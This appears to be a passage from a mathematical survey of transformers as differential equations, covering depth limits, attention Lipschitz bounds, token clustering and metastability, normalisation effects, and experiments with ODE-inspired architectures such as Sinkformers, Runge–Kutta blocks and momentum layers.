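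Ordinary transformers contain neither factor, but normalisation has a similar effect. In a Pre-LN model with independent updates of length one, the running sum is about √k long after k layers, so the next update changes it by a fraction of about 1/√k, which is the stochastic scaling. At layer 96, the relative change is about 0.1. If the updates shared a common direction, the length would grow in proportion to k and the relative change would fall as 1/k.

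### Smoothness during training

Weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer at initialisation tend to stay smooth during training. Neighbouring layers receive nearly the same tokens and gradients, so their weights change in nearly the same way. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* proves this for linear layers, provided that the initial loss is small and neighbouring weights initially differ by at most order 1/L.

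Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs*, extend the result to two-layer perceptrons, the kind of block in a transformer's feed-forward part. All layers start with the same random input matrix and an output matrix of zeros. Training follows clipped gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a limit on the size of each gradient. After training for a time T, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most K/L, where K grows exponentially with T but does not depend on the depth L. The trained network therefore converges to an ODE as L increases. Their proof for unlimited training time requires the layer width to exceed a constant times the number of training examples, which is unrealistic for a language model.

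Practitioners rarely give all layers the same initial weights, and when the initial weights are independent, the trained weights need not vary smoothly from layer to layer. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) found that the running sum of trained weights across layers looked like a random walk in a fully connected residual network. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) treats smooth and diffusive weights as mutually exclusive regimes. Neither result concerns language models, so smoothness has to be measured separately for them.

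*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows that an ODE can emerge even if individual weights never become smooth in depth. It considers a network with M units per layer, independent initial weights and a factor of 1/L. Over many layers, the random parts of the weights largely cancel, while the parts learned in training add up. In the limit, the token follows a "mean ODE", whose velocity at each depth is a unit's effect averaged over the distribution of weights at that depth. This distribution varies smoothly with depth.

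After a fixed number of gradient steps, the error is of order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term is the usual Euler error, and the second comes from replacing an average with a sample of LM units. In a small experiment with one unit per layer, Chizat found that 0.15/L + 0.22/√L fitted the errors well. At 96 layers this formula gives an Euler error of 0.002 and a sampling error of 0.022, so the random weights contribute far more error than the step length.

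At the start of training, the mean ODE leaves its input unchanged because the layers' average contribution is zero, which agrees with the earlier result for 1/L. A factor of 1/√L would keep the initial randomness visible, but Chizat points out that the random weights would then dominate the learned changes so strongly that each block would respond almost linearly to changes in its weights. Experiments suggest this may harm performance.

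In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) let the token dimension D grow with the width M and depth L. The sampling error becomes √(D/(LM)), and the finite dimension adds another error term. If M = D and L = 96, the sampling term is about 0.10 and the Euler term 0.01, omitting constants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the argument that removed an earlier restriction on D relative to M. The theorem applies to perceptron blocks.

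### Theorems that cover attention

Chizat lists the attention head as a possible unit but develops the detailed theory for perceptrons. Attention is harder because its output depends on products of the query, key and value matrices. Gibson and Reisinger (2026) point out in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* that the gradient can grow as the cube of the weights, so error bounds could become enormous if training made the weights large.

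Their solution relies on AdamW, the optimiser that most large language models use. AdamW limits the size of each gradient-based update and separately shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction (weight decay). Once a weight is large enough, the decay exceeds the update, so all weights stay within a fixed range throughout training.

For L layers with H heads each, Gibson and Reisinger prove that after a fixed number of training steps the tokens and gradients are within a constant times

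1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) H^(1/2))

of their values in an ODE limit. With 96 layers and 96 heads, the terms are 0.010 and 0.022, and with a single head the second rises to 0.22. The limiting model has infinitely many heads, because independent weights at neighbouring depths have no continuous limit of their own. The error still vanishes with depth when H is fixed, but more slowly. The bound holds for all inputs of limited size at once and does not depend on the number of tokens. However, the model consists only of unmasked attention with explicit factors of 1/L and 1/H, and has no feed-forward blocks or normalisation.

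Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, start from a transformer with infinitely many layers and heads. They show that its token density has a unique evolution, even when the weights change abruptly with depth. Gradient flow on the weights is also well defined if the value matrices are initially bounded. It reaches the lowest possible training loss if the initial loss is small enough and the network can respond to every possible error signal. They do not estimate how close a transformer of finite depth comes to this limit, and they too leave out the causal mask.

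*A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) includes the feed-forward block, but it derives the ODE from the layers only formally, and its theorems concern the resulting continuous model. Each of these analyses omits something that a language model has. None yields a heat equation by itself, because their limits keep β fixed and the tokens therefore follow the transformer PDE. A heat equation also requires a narrow attention window, which makes attention more sensitive to small changes.

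### How much attention can magnify a change

Every error bound above depends on a Lipschitz constant. For dot-product attention, no single constant works for inputs of all sizes, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes in its review of the subject. Suppose a query at position x on a line attends to two tokens at −R and R. The average is then

R tanh(βRx)

which has slope βR² at x = 0. With β = 1, attention magnifies a small movement of the query by a factor of 1 if R = 1 and by a factor of 100 if R = 10. The query sits between two competitors, and when they are long, a tiny shift decides which one wins.

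Normalisation limits this effect by keeping the norms of the tokens that enter attention small, but the number of tokens still matters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens of bounded norm, attention's Lipschitz constant is at most a constant times √n. They measure a change as the square root of the summed squared movements of all tokens. If every token attends to the same one, moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by δ, a total change of √n δ.

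Castin and colleagues confirmed with artificial inputs that this rate is attainable for realistic input lengths. On text excerpts of 2 to 100 tokens, the constant grew more slowly, roughly as n^(1/4), in pretrained BERT models and an untrained GPT-2. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had token vectors with larger norms after normalisation.

The dependence on n comes partly from how one measures the change. Gibson and Reisinger's bounds on the effect of moving the attended tokens do not depend on n. For identity matrices and tokens of length at most one, they are

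- 1 + 2β, if the change is the largest movement of any token
- (1 + 2β)e^β, if it is the root-mean-square movement

At β = 8 these are 17 and about 51,000. The second is so large because moving one token among thousands barely changes the root mean square, but can move every output if that token gets most of the attention.

The largest movement is the more useful measure for Euler's method, since each layer introduces a small error in every token. A token's own movement, which shifts its query, adds at most β to the bound, so Λ is at most 25 at β = 8. But the Euler bound contains e^Λ, and e²⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Even with C = 1, it would take more than a billion layers to guarantee an error below one. The theorems establish convergence, but these bounds give no useful guarantee for a transformer with 96 layers. The actual error could be far smaller, as it was for dx/dt = −x, but determining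 it requires measuring the paths.

Some architectures reduce Λ by design. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a bound for Sinkhorn attention that does not depend on sequence length. This is plausible because the columns of the attention matrix also sum to one, so no token can receive full attention from all the others. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that its version of attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when all inputs have length one in the norm it uses.

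### Three meanings of stability

Papers on the continuous view use the word "stable" in three senses. A forward pass is stable if a small change to the input stays small through all the layers. A numerical scheme is stable if its errors do not build up from step to step. Training is stable if gradients keep a reasonable size and the optimiser does not diverge.

In the forward pass, an update with step size h multiplies the difference between two states by at most 1 + hΛ. Over 24 layers with Λ = 1, this gives a bound of about 17 million for h = 1 but only 2.7 for h = 1/24. If h = 1/L, the bound approaches e^Λ as the number of layers L goes to infinity. Analysing the ODE can give a tighter bound when differences shrink, as they do for dx/dt = −x.

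The numerical scheme can be unstable even when the ODE is stable, as when Euler steps for dx/dt = −x are too long. Small steps approximate dx/dt = x accurately, but they also reproduce the growing gap between solutions that start close together. A better approximation to an ODE therefore makes the forward pass more robust only if the ODE itself is robust.

During training, gradients pass back through the same layers, so the limit of 1 + hΛ per layer applies to them too. A factor of 1/L therefore keeps them from exploding with depth as long as Λ stays bounded. This follows from the chain rule even if the weights jump from layer to layer, so it is not evidence that the network follows an ODE. It also doesn't guarantee stable training. The network that Marion, Wu and colleagues study starts as an exact discretisation of an ODE, but its weights can diverge in finite training time without clipping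 or further assumptions.

Unlike the chain rule, the continuous view predicts that the same training will lead networks of different depths towards the same function, if they use the 1/L factor and suitably scaled learning rates. The differences between the networks should also shrink at a known rate. Chizat's small experiments showed this behaviour.

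## What the continuous models predict for very deep stacks

Adding layers without changing the step size increases the total time, and the question is then where the tokens end up. In attention without residual connections, all the tokens become identical, usually within a few layers, and the proof needs no differential equation.

### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied stacks in which each layer replaces every token with its attention output. They subtracted the same best-fitting vector from all tokens and measured the size r of what remained, which is zero when the tokens are identical. For a single head they prove that one layer changes this spread to at most

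c r³

where c depends on the size of the weight matrices and the dimension of the queries. If c = 1, a spread of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. The exponent triples with every layer, so the convergence is doubly exponential.

The third power arises because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Write each token as a common vector plus a deviation of size r. Score terms that are constant along a row cancel in the softmax, and terms that are the same in all rows give every token the same weights. The only remaining term is a product of two deviations, so the rows of the attention matrix differ only by order r². If the rows were identical, every token would receive the same average and the collapse would be complete after one layer. The deviations left after the layer therefore come from the differences between rows multiplied by the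 original deviations, which makes them of order r³.

The bound guarantees collapse only if r starts below 1/√c, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside that range. With H heads, c is H times larger. A feed-forward block multiplies c by its Lipschitz constant, so it can slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues also argue that normalisation cannot help, because rescaling never raises the rank of a matrix. But they absorb the rescaling into the value weights, which can make c larger, so their argument does not show that normalisation leaves the speed of collapse unchanged.

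Residual connections let a signal skip layers. A stack of 12 single-head layers has 4,096 routes from input to output, one of which skips every layer and leaves the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues prove that, with these connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the spread from shrinking at any depth. In their simplest example, all value matrices are zero, which switches attention off. Collapse is therefore not inevitable with residual connections, but we can infer little from this example about networks whose attention is active. Dong and colleagues left a sharp lower bound as an open problem.

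In a Post-LN network with identity weight matrices and active attention, tokens that are already close together collapse exponentially. Suppose the tokens are unit vectors m + δᵢ with small deviations δᵢ. Attention returns roughly m for each token, so the residual sum is roughly 2m + δᵢ, and normalisation scales this to roughly m + δᵢ/2. Each layer therefore halves the deviations instead of cubing them, which makes the collapse slower. With other weights, the tokens may not collapse at all.

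### Clustering on the sphere

The clustering theorems concern attention on the unit sphere with identity matrices,

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ. Rigollet states the main result for any finite number of tokens in three or more dimensions and any β ≥ 0: almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at one point. The exceptions include two groups at exactly opposite points, whose pulls cancel. Tokens drawn at random from a smooth density form such an exception with probability zero. The circle needed a separate proof, which now exists.

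The proof uses the interaction energy, the sum of exp(β⟨xᵢ,xⱼ⟩) over all pairs, which rises along every path. Łojasiewicz's inequality then implies that each path converges to a single stationary point. The proof must then show that every stationary point other than a single cluster is a saddle, where some small perturbation raises the energy.

To find that push, move all the tokens towards a common direction w and compute the second derivative of the energy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, average this derivative over different directions w. In their formula, a pair of tokens with cosine q contributes a positive multiple of

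(1 − q)(d − 2 − q)

plus a term that is never negative. In three or more dimensions, this is positive for every pair of distinct tokens, so at least one direction raises the energy. On the circle it equals −q(1 − q), which is negative for tokens less than 90° apart, and the argument fails. The centre-stable manifold theorem completes the proof by showing that the starting arrangements that flow into saddles have zero volume.

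This argument does not show how fast the tokens converge, but if they all start in a common open hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast. Random tokens almost surely share a hemisphere when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, as with 1,000 random tokens in 4,096 dimensions. But the rate depends on the starting arrangement, and for large β it can be exponentially small in β.

Two steps of the proof do not carry over to infinitely many tokens. The first is a Łojasiewicz inequality, which fails near the maximum energy. If a share 1 − ε of the tokens sits at the north pole and the rest at the south pole, the arrangement is stationary for every ε, and its energy approaches the maximum as ε shrinks to zero. A finite sequence of n tokens avoids this problem because a nonzero ε is at least 1/n. The second step uses the centre-stable manifold theorem, which has no known counterpart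 for densities.

For attention without the softmax denominator, Chen and colleagues prove that a density with a nonzero mean converges to a point at the rate e^(−t/100) if β is below a threshold that depends on the density. A small β makes all the weights nearly equal, so distant tokens still attract one another.

Some restriction on β is necessary. In one counterexample, β is 100 and the tokens lie on a circle. One third of them are within 0.01 radians of one point, and the other two thirds are within 0.01 radians of the opposite point. Each group shrinks to a point and stays there. The example relies on perfect symmetry, but the exponential weight between the groups is e⁻²⁰⁰ times the weight within them, so even slightly misaligned groups would take an extremely long time to merge.

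### Clusters that outlast the network

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that separate clusters can persist for a very long time. Their tokens start in several small caps on the sphere, each of height ε. Let α be the largest cosine between points in different caps, with the caps enlarged to twice their height. The tokens in each cap first merge almost completely, and they stay in their enlarged cap until a time of at least

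(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β)

With 32 tokens, ε = 0.01, α = 0 and β = 20, the theorem guarantees tight clusters from about time 1,200 until at least time 150,000. In this example, the theorem requires β to exceed about 13.

Their simulation used only five random tokens on a circle, with β = 4. Two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. No arrangement of five tokens at β = 4 can satisfy the theorem's separation condition, so metastability also occurs where the proof does not apply. If a layer lasts roughly one unit of time, a 96-layer network would stop well before these clusters merged.

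Clusters move slowly because each token attends almost entirely to its own cluster, which makes the gradient of the energy exponentially small. A theorem by Otto and Reznikoff shows that a gradient flow stays near a region where the gradient is small for a time inversely proportional to the size of the gradient. The energy therefore stays nearly constant for long periods and rises suddenly whenever two clusters merge.

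The number of early clusters on a circle grows roughly as √β. This scaling agrees with the fastest-growing ripple in the density, which has about √(2β) peaks around the circle, or ten at β = 50. Rigollet also reports an estimate of order √(β log β), from counting the peaks of the smoothed density for Gaussian tokens on a line.

Metastability also occurs in models with discrete layers. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) studies layers in flat space that each move a token a fraction γ of the way to its attention average. When β is infinite and the key–query matrix is positive definite, each token moves toward one corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the tokens. Under mild conditions the corners stay fixed, and every layer multiplies a token's distance from its corner by 1 − γ. On a sphere every token is a corner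 of the hull, so in the same limit no token moves.

For finite β, Alcalde and colleagues prove that tokens stay near the corners for a number of layers that grows exponentially with β. The proof applies to a randomised version of attention, in which a token moves towards one other token drawn with probability equal to its attention weight. Ordinary attention moves the token towards the attention-weighted average instead. For ordinary attention, they prove that the tokens eventually collapse to one point when γ is small enough.

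Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, let the dimension grow with the number of tokens N. For tokens of unit length, their inverse temperature is b√N, where b is a constant. If Δ is the smallest gap between the cosine within a cluster, which is 1, and the cosine with the nearest other cluster, small clusters last for about

exp(b√N Δ) / (γN)

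layers. With N = 1,024, γ = 0.3 and Δ = 1, this is about 10 layers for b = 0.25 and 29,000 for b = 0.5. Simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens followed the predicted scaling.

Random starting tokens collapsed to one cluster when b was small. Above a threshold, one large cluster coexisted with many tiny ones, and at still higher b only tiny clusters remained. For fixed N these clusters may eventually merge, but if N goes to infinity first, they never do. To predict what "infinitely deep" attention does, we therefore need to specify how the depth compares with the time the clusters last before merging.

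### Equal angles

The timing is easiest to calculate in the equal-cosine model that also gave the log n scaling of β. Let ρ be the cosine between every pair of tokens. Symmetry keeps the angles equal at all later times, which leaves one equation to solve. With the softmax denominator Z = e^β + (n−1)e^(βρ), token i has velocity

dxᵢ/dt = (e^(βρ)/Z) Σₖ (xₖ − ρxᵢ)

with the sum running over the other tokens. In the inner product with another token xⱼ, the term k = j contributes 1 − ρ² and each of the remaining n − 2 terms contributes ρ − ρ². Both tokens in the pair move, which doubles the result:

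dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)(1 − ρ)(1 + (n−1)ρ) / (e^β + (n−1)e^(βρ))

Random tokens in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so ρ starts near zero. There it grows at a rate of 2/(e^β + n − 1), which for 32 tokens is 0.059 at β = 1 and 0.00025 at β = 9. At β = 9, each token attends almost only to itself, so the others barely change its direction. The growth then speeds up as the tokens get closer, because they attend to one another more.

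Near collapse, the gap 1 − ρ falls as e^(−2t) for every β, so the differential equation divides it by 7.4 per unit of time. An actual Post-LN layer is somewhat slower. It halves the deviations, which divides the gap by 4.

Rigollet's survey compares this model with simulations of 32 randomly placed tokens. As the dimension rose from 8 to 1,024, the boundary between clustered and unclustered states on a plot of time and β became sharper and lined up with the equal-angle prediction.

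### How normalisation changes the speed

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, compare normalisation schemes by writing the equation for the directions θᵢ = xᵢ/|xᵢ| as

dθᵢ/dt = (1/sᵢ) Pᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ θⱼ

with sᵢ = 1 for Post-LN and sᵢ = rᵢ, the length of the running sum, for Pre-LN. As the tokens align, each layer adds almost a full unit of length in the shared direction, so r grows like t and the turning slows down. The gap then falls as 1/t² instead of e^(−2t).

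In the equal-angle model of a Pre-LN network, the distance between tokens grows slightly, because the difference between two attention outputs is a positive multiple of θᵢ − θⱼ. The angle between the tokens shrinks only because the part they share grows much faster. The final normalisation discards length, so the tokens look alike after it.

Solving the equations for 32 perpendicular tokens of length one gives the following times for ρ to reach 0.9.

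| β | Initial speed of ρ | Post-LN | Pre-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 7.2 | 320 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 176 | over 10⁷⁵ |

The last entry is so large because a token that attends to itself gets longer without turning. Its angular speed then falls as 1/t, so the total angle it turns grows only as log t. After 96 units of time at β = 9, ρ is about 0.04 under Post-LN and 0.001 under Pre-LN. At β = 1 the two schemes separate later, with ρ reaching 0.999 at time 5.3 under Post-LN and at time 36 under Pre-LN.

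Karagodin and colleagues conclude that Pre-LN makes better use of depth because it delays collapse. But slow collapse is not an advantage in itself, because it also means that late layers change the directions very little. Their paper cites evidence that deep layers in language models act almost like the identity.

Peri-LN also normalises the attention output. The average of many nearly perpendicular tokens is short, so scaling it to length one speeds up the first layers. For 32 tokens at β = 1, the initial speed rises from 0.059 to 0.32, but the late approach still follows 1/t². Karagodin and colleagues favour Peri-LN for this combination but did not test it by training a model. A Post-LN variant that divides the update at time t by √(t+1) lies between the two extremes, with a gap of order e^(−4√t).

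Their more general theorem confirms the ranking without assuming equal angles, but only for tokens that have almost merged. With 32 tokens and β = 1, all cosines must exceed 0.99999. Their proof that tokens eventually cluster under Pre-LN also does not rule out that some token's length repeatedly almost stops growing, except when the number of tokens n is less than e^β. For 1,000 tokens, this requires β above 6.9.

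With independent random weights, the lengths grow like √t instead of t, so the predicted 1/t² rate need not hold. In simulations with random weights and 512-dimensional tokens, Post-LN still collapsed faster than Pre-LN and Peri-LN, so the ordering of the schemes by collapse speed seems more robust than the exact rates.

### Other matrices, positions and masks

The value matrix can change the outcome. Pham and colleagues analyse attention without normalisation or feed-forward blocks through the matrix B = MV⁻¹, where M = QᵀK. If B is symmetric and positive definite, the distance between any two tokens, measured with B, never shrinks. If B is negative definite, the distance never grows, and if M is also positive definite, all tokens converge to zero. B is positive definite when Q, K and V are identity matrices, which is why tokens can align in direction while moving apart.

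With V = −I and M = I, the tokens shrink to the origin in flat space because the leading term −x shortens every token. Normalisation removes this effect, and on the sphere the tokens repel one another and spread out. Convergence to zero in flat space therefore does not imply that the tokens' directions become alike.

Pham and colleagues also trained language models with constrained matrices. On the WikiText-103 benchmark, test perplexity (lower is better) was 33.05 with matrices from the convergent case, 32.07 with those from the divergent case and 32.37 without constraints. This order fits their expectation that convergence hurts, but the differences are small, and constraining the weights can affect performance in other ways.

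On the sphere, Chen and colleagues extend part of the clustering argument to the case V = M, where M is symmetric, its three largest eigenvalues are equal and positive, and no other eigenvalue exceeds them in absolute value. Under these conditions, the only local maxima of the energy are single clusters. The heat-phase result also requires repeated eigenvalues.

Simulations suggest that clustering itself is less sensitive to changes in the model. Alcalde and colleagues ran their discrete model in the plane at β = 10 and tested three changes separately: adding a feed-forward block, using a 45° rotation as the value matrix, and making the key–query matrix asymmetric. In each case, tokens gathered near the corners, stayed there for a while and eventually merged. The feed-forward block could speed up the merging. These experiments used fixed weights, so they do not show what happens when weights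 differ between layers.

The effect of position information depends on where it enters the model. If every attention layer adds a vector pᵢ to token i, then xᵢ + pᵢ follows the original equation. In Pham and colleagues' convergent case, token i therefore ends at −pᵢ, so tokens at different positions stay distinct. The original transformer adds these vectors once, before the first layer, which changes only the starting point. Rotary embeddings alter the attention scores in every layer. In a trained model from which they had removed normalisation and feed-forward blocks, Pham and colleagues found that token lengths and distances grew faster with rotary than with sinusoidal encodings, but they have no theorem for this case.

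In the sphere model with identity matrices, a causal mask keeps the first token fixed, because that token attends only to itself. The second token moves towards the first along the shortest arc, unless it starts exactly opposite. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that the whole sequence eventually forms a single cluster, which must be at the first token's fixed position. Long-lived intermediate clusters still appear with masking. In the paper's simulation, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and these hardly moved until at least time 500.

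### Adding noise

Independent random motion of each token opposes clustering. Add Brownian motion of strength √(2/κ) to the velocity v, so that a smaller κ means more noise. In the limit of many tokens, their distribution μ follows

∂μ/∂t = κ⁻¹Δμ − ∇·(μv)

In Rigollet's survey, both terms on the right have the opposite sign, which would make noise concentrate the tokens. The signs above are correct because the equation must reduce to the continuity equation when the noise vanishes.

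This Laplacian does not require a narrow attention window. When the window is narrow and softmax attention attracts tokens, attention contributes approximately −β⁻¹Δμ in the same units of time. A formal calculation then gives

∂μ/∂t ≈ (κ⁻¹ − β⁻¹)Δμ

so noise prevents broad clusters from forming when κ is smaller than β. At β = 50, the balance lies at a random displacement of about 0.2 in each direction per unit of time, slightly more than the width of the attention window.

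For β = 0 on the circle, the exact threshold is κ = 2. The uniform distribution is the only stationary state for κ ≤ 2, and a clustered state exists for κ > 2. Rigollet describes a quantitative theory for positive β as largely open. This equation describes a modified network, because standard transformers add no independent noise to each token when they run.

### Tests at finite depth

A finite network cannot refute a theorem about infinite time. If its tokens remain distinct after 96 layers, they might still merge later, and metastability predicts such a delay. If they become identical, the cause could be any mechanism that repeatedly averages them, including the one Dong and colleagues describe. The informative predictions therefore concern rates and the order of events.

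In a Pre-LN network near collapse, doubling the number of layers should divide the gap 1 − ρ by about four, whereas in a Post-LN network adding a single layer should have the same effect. An experiment could distinguish these rates well before the tokens became numerically identical, provided the attention update stayed close to the simple model. A second check for Pre-LN networks is that the angles between tokens should shrink while the distances between the unnormalised tokens do not. If those distances fall too, some other part of the network must be bringing the tokens together.

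Changing the inverse temperature β would test the equal-angle model more directly. For 32 nearly perpendicular tokens, raising β from 1 to 5 should make ρ change about five times more slowly at first. A researcher could rescale the attention scores of an existing network and measure the change without retraining. If ρ did not slow down, the equal-angle model would be wrong for that network, even if its tokens eventually clustered.

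Detecting metastability requires measurements at many layers, since several clusters in one snapshot could equally reflect slow, steady movement. The theory predicts that the clusters stay nearly fixed for a long stretch and that the closest pair merges first. Models that reuse the same weights in every layer, such as ALBERT, suit this test best because they can run for more layers than they had in training, which extends the time without changing the equation. In an ordinary network, each layer has different weights, so a sudden merger could come from those weights instead of the slow attraction between clusters.

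## Experiments with architectures built on the diffusion or ODE view

Another way to test the continuous view is to design a network from it and see whether that network outperforms an ordinary transformer. These experiments produce clear scores, but a higher score may not be due to the equation, because a new design often also changes the amount of computation or the number of parameters, and either change can raise the score.

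### Balanced attention

Sander and colleagues compared Sinkformers with ordinary transformers on several small tasks. Sinkhorn's algorithm adds no parameters, and training took 2% to 8% longer per epoch in the three tasks for which they give times. The table shows median test results. ModelNet40 is a collection of 3D shapes in 40 categories, and BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

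| Task and model | Runs | Softmax | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, Set Transformer | 4 | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| ModelNet40, Point Cloud Transformer | 4 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Cats and dogs, vision transformer | 5 | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 6 | 34.68 | 34.73 |

With the Set Transformer, the worst Sinkformer run (88.1%) beat the best softmax run (87.8%). With the Point Cloud Transformer, the two methods' results overlap, and the best single run (93.2%) used softmax.

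The only large gain comes from the Set Transformer, the model that the heat-equation theorem fits least well. Its encoder has only two attention layers, which save computation by passing information between points through a small set of learned vectors. The attention matrices are therefore not square, so their rows and columns cannot all sum to one. The experiments also do not impose the theorem's condition V = −QᵀK.

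A simpler explanation is that Sinkhorn's algorithm, by balancing the columns of the attention matrix, gives every token the same total attention, whereas under the softmax a token can receive almost none from the others. An experiment on handwritten digits fits this explanation. The model had a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block, so it had no depth for a differential equation to describe. The two kinds of attention are identical when the whole image forms one token, and Sinkhorn attention did better when smaller patches gave the model more tokens.

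The translation experiment also shows how far training moves ordinary attention towards balanced columns, the tendency that motivated the Sinkformer. Sander and colleagues took a trained transformer with a BLEU score of 34.43 and replaced the encoder's softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm without changing any weights. The median score fell to 33.81. The swap would not have changed the score if the columns had been perfectly balanced, so the attention was close to balanced but not exactly. Five more epochs of training brought both versions to the nearly equal scores in the table.

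Column sums near one are weak evidence for diffusion, because attention patterns that don't average over a small neighbourhood can also produce them. The sums equal one if every token attends only to itself, or if every token attends equally to all the others.

### More accurate solvers

If a layer is an Euler step, a better solver might get more out of the same weights. Li, Du and colleagues (2022), in *ODE Transformer*, tried this for translation with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the velocity several times per step and combine the results. The second-order version, RK2, computes

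F₁ = F(x),  F₂ = F(x + F₁),  x ← x + ½(F₁ + F₂)

with the same weights in both evaluations, and the fourth-order version, RK4, uses four. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x, where a single Euler step gives 0 instead of 0.368, RK2 gives 0.5 and RK4 gives 0.375.

Li and colleagues changed only the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. The table gives their BLEU scores for English–German translation. For learned RK2, training also sets the weights of F₁ and F₂.

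| Encoder | Parameters | Ordinary | RK2 | Learned RK2 | RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 61 million | 27.89 | 28.67 | 28.89 | 29.03 |
| 24 layers | 118 million | 29.43 | 29.85 | 30.29 | 29.80 |
| 6 wide layers | 211 million | 29.21 | 30.11 | 30.53 | 30.39 |
| 12 wide layers | 286 million | 29.91 | 30.58 | 30.77 | 30.55 |

Models in the same row have the same number of parameters, but RK2 needs twice and RK4 four times the encoder computation of the ordinary model. Comparing different rows is fairer on computation. A 6-layer RK4 encoder evaluates as many layers as an ordinary 24-layer one and translates at about the same speed. It has half the parameters and scores 29.03, against 29.43 for the ordinary model. The wide 6-layer RK2 encoder scores 30.11, against 29.91 for an ordinary encoder with 12 wide layers, which runs at the same speed and has a third more parameters.

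These blocks can use computation well, but most of the improvement seems to come from running each layer a second time, not from numerical accuracy. Li and colleagues also tried x ← x + F₁ + F₂, which is what two ordinary layers with identical weights compute. With six layers it scored 28.77, slightly more than textbook RK2. They tested the leapfrog method too, which is second-order accurate with only one evaluation per layer, although it can be unstable when solutions decay. It scored 28.07, only 0.18 above the ordinary model.

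A test on a small language-modelling dataset supports the same conclusion. A one-layer model had a perplexity of 142.3 with the ordinary update, 132.7 when the layer ran twice, 131.8 with RK2 and 126.9 with RK4. Li and colleagues interpret perplexity here as the solver's truncation error. But perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. Measuring truncation error would require the exact solution of the supposed ODE, which nobody knows.

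At 24 layers, the gains from RK2 and RK4 shrink to about 0.4 BLEU. Under the ODE view, this would happen if the extra layers shortened the steps, because Euler's method would then leave less error to correct. It would also happen if extra computation had diminishing returns. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to vanishing gradients, because their formula for the RK2 gradient contains a factor of ½ for every block. However, the formula multiplies each ½ by 1 + g, and g is close to 1 when a layer changes its input only slightly, so each product is also close to 1.

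### Attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel

A parallel layer, as in Google's PaLM, computes attention and the feed-forward block from the same input and adds the two outputs. This is one Euler step for the combined velocity, without the usual splitting. The parallel and sequential designs differ only by the change the attention update makes to the feed-forward output. For a step of length h, this difference is of order h², or 1/L in total over L layers, so with short steps the order of the blocks should hardly matter.

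In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) trained both designs on the same data in the same order and measured validation loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the sequential design's loss was lower by 0.024 with 12 layers (2.990 against 3.014) and by 0.012 with 24 layers (2.758 against 2.770). On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the two designs had almost the same loss.

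The gap halves when the depth doubles, as the 1/L estimate predicts, but a single pair of models can't establish a scaling law. The 24-layer model is also wider, and each design has its own trained weights, so the difference in loss need not follow the difference between two solutions of one ODE.

Symmetric splitting puts half an attention step on each side of the feed-forward block, or half a feed-forward step on each side of the attention block, and is second-order accurate. Combined with momentum, it reached losses of 1.074 and 1.077 on TinyStories, compared with 1.078 for sequential blocks with momentum. Here too, greater accuracy made little difference to the loss, and it required 50% more block evaluations.

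### Momentum between layers

If attention and feed-forward blocks act like gradient steps on an energy, known ways to speed up gradient descent suggest new layers. Zimin and colleagues give each token a velocity v that carries over from one block to the next:

v ← βv + γF(x + μv),  x ← x + v

Here β, γ and μ are learned numbers, and F is the attention or feed-forward block. β is now a momentum factor, not the inverse temperature. When μ is above zero, F is applied to an estimate of where the token is going, as in Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. When μ = 0, the rule is Polyak's older heavy-ball method. Neither method needs extra block evaluations. The table gives the best validation losses.

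| Update | TinyStories, 12 layers | OpenWebText, 12 layers | OpenWebText, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.106 | 2.990 | 2.758 |
| Heavy ball | 1.083 | 2.925 | 2.705 |
| Nesterov | 1.078 | 2.920 | 2.702 |

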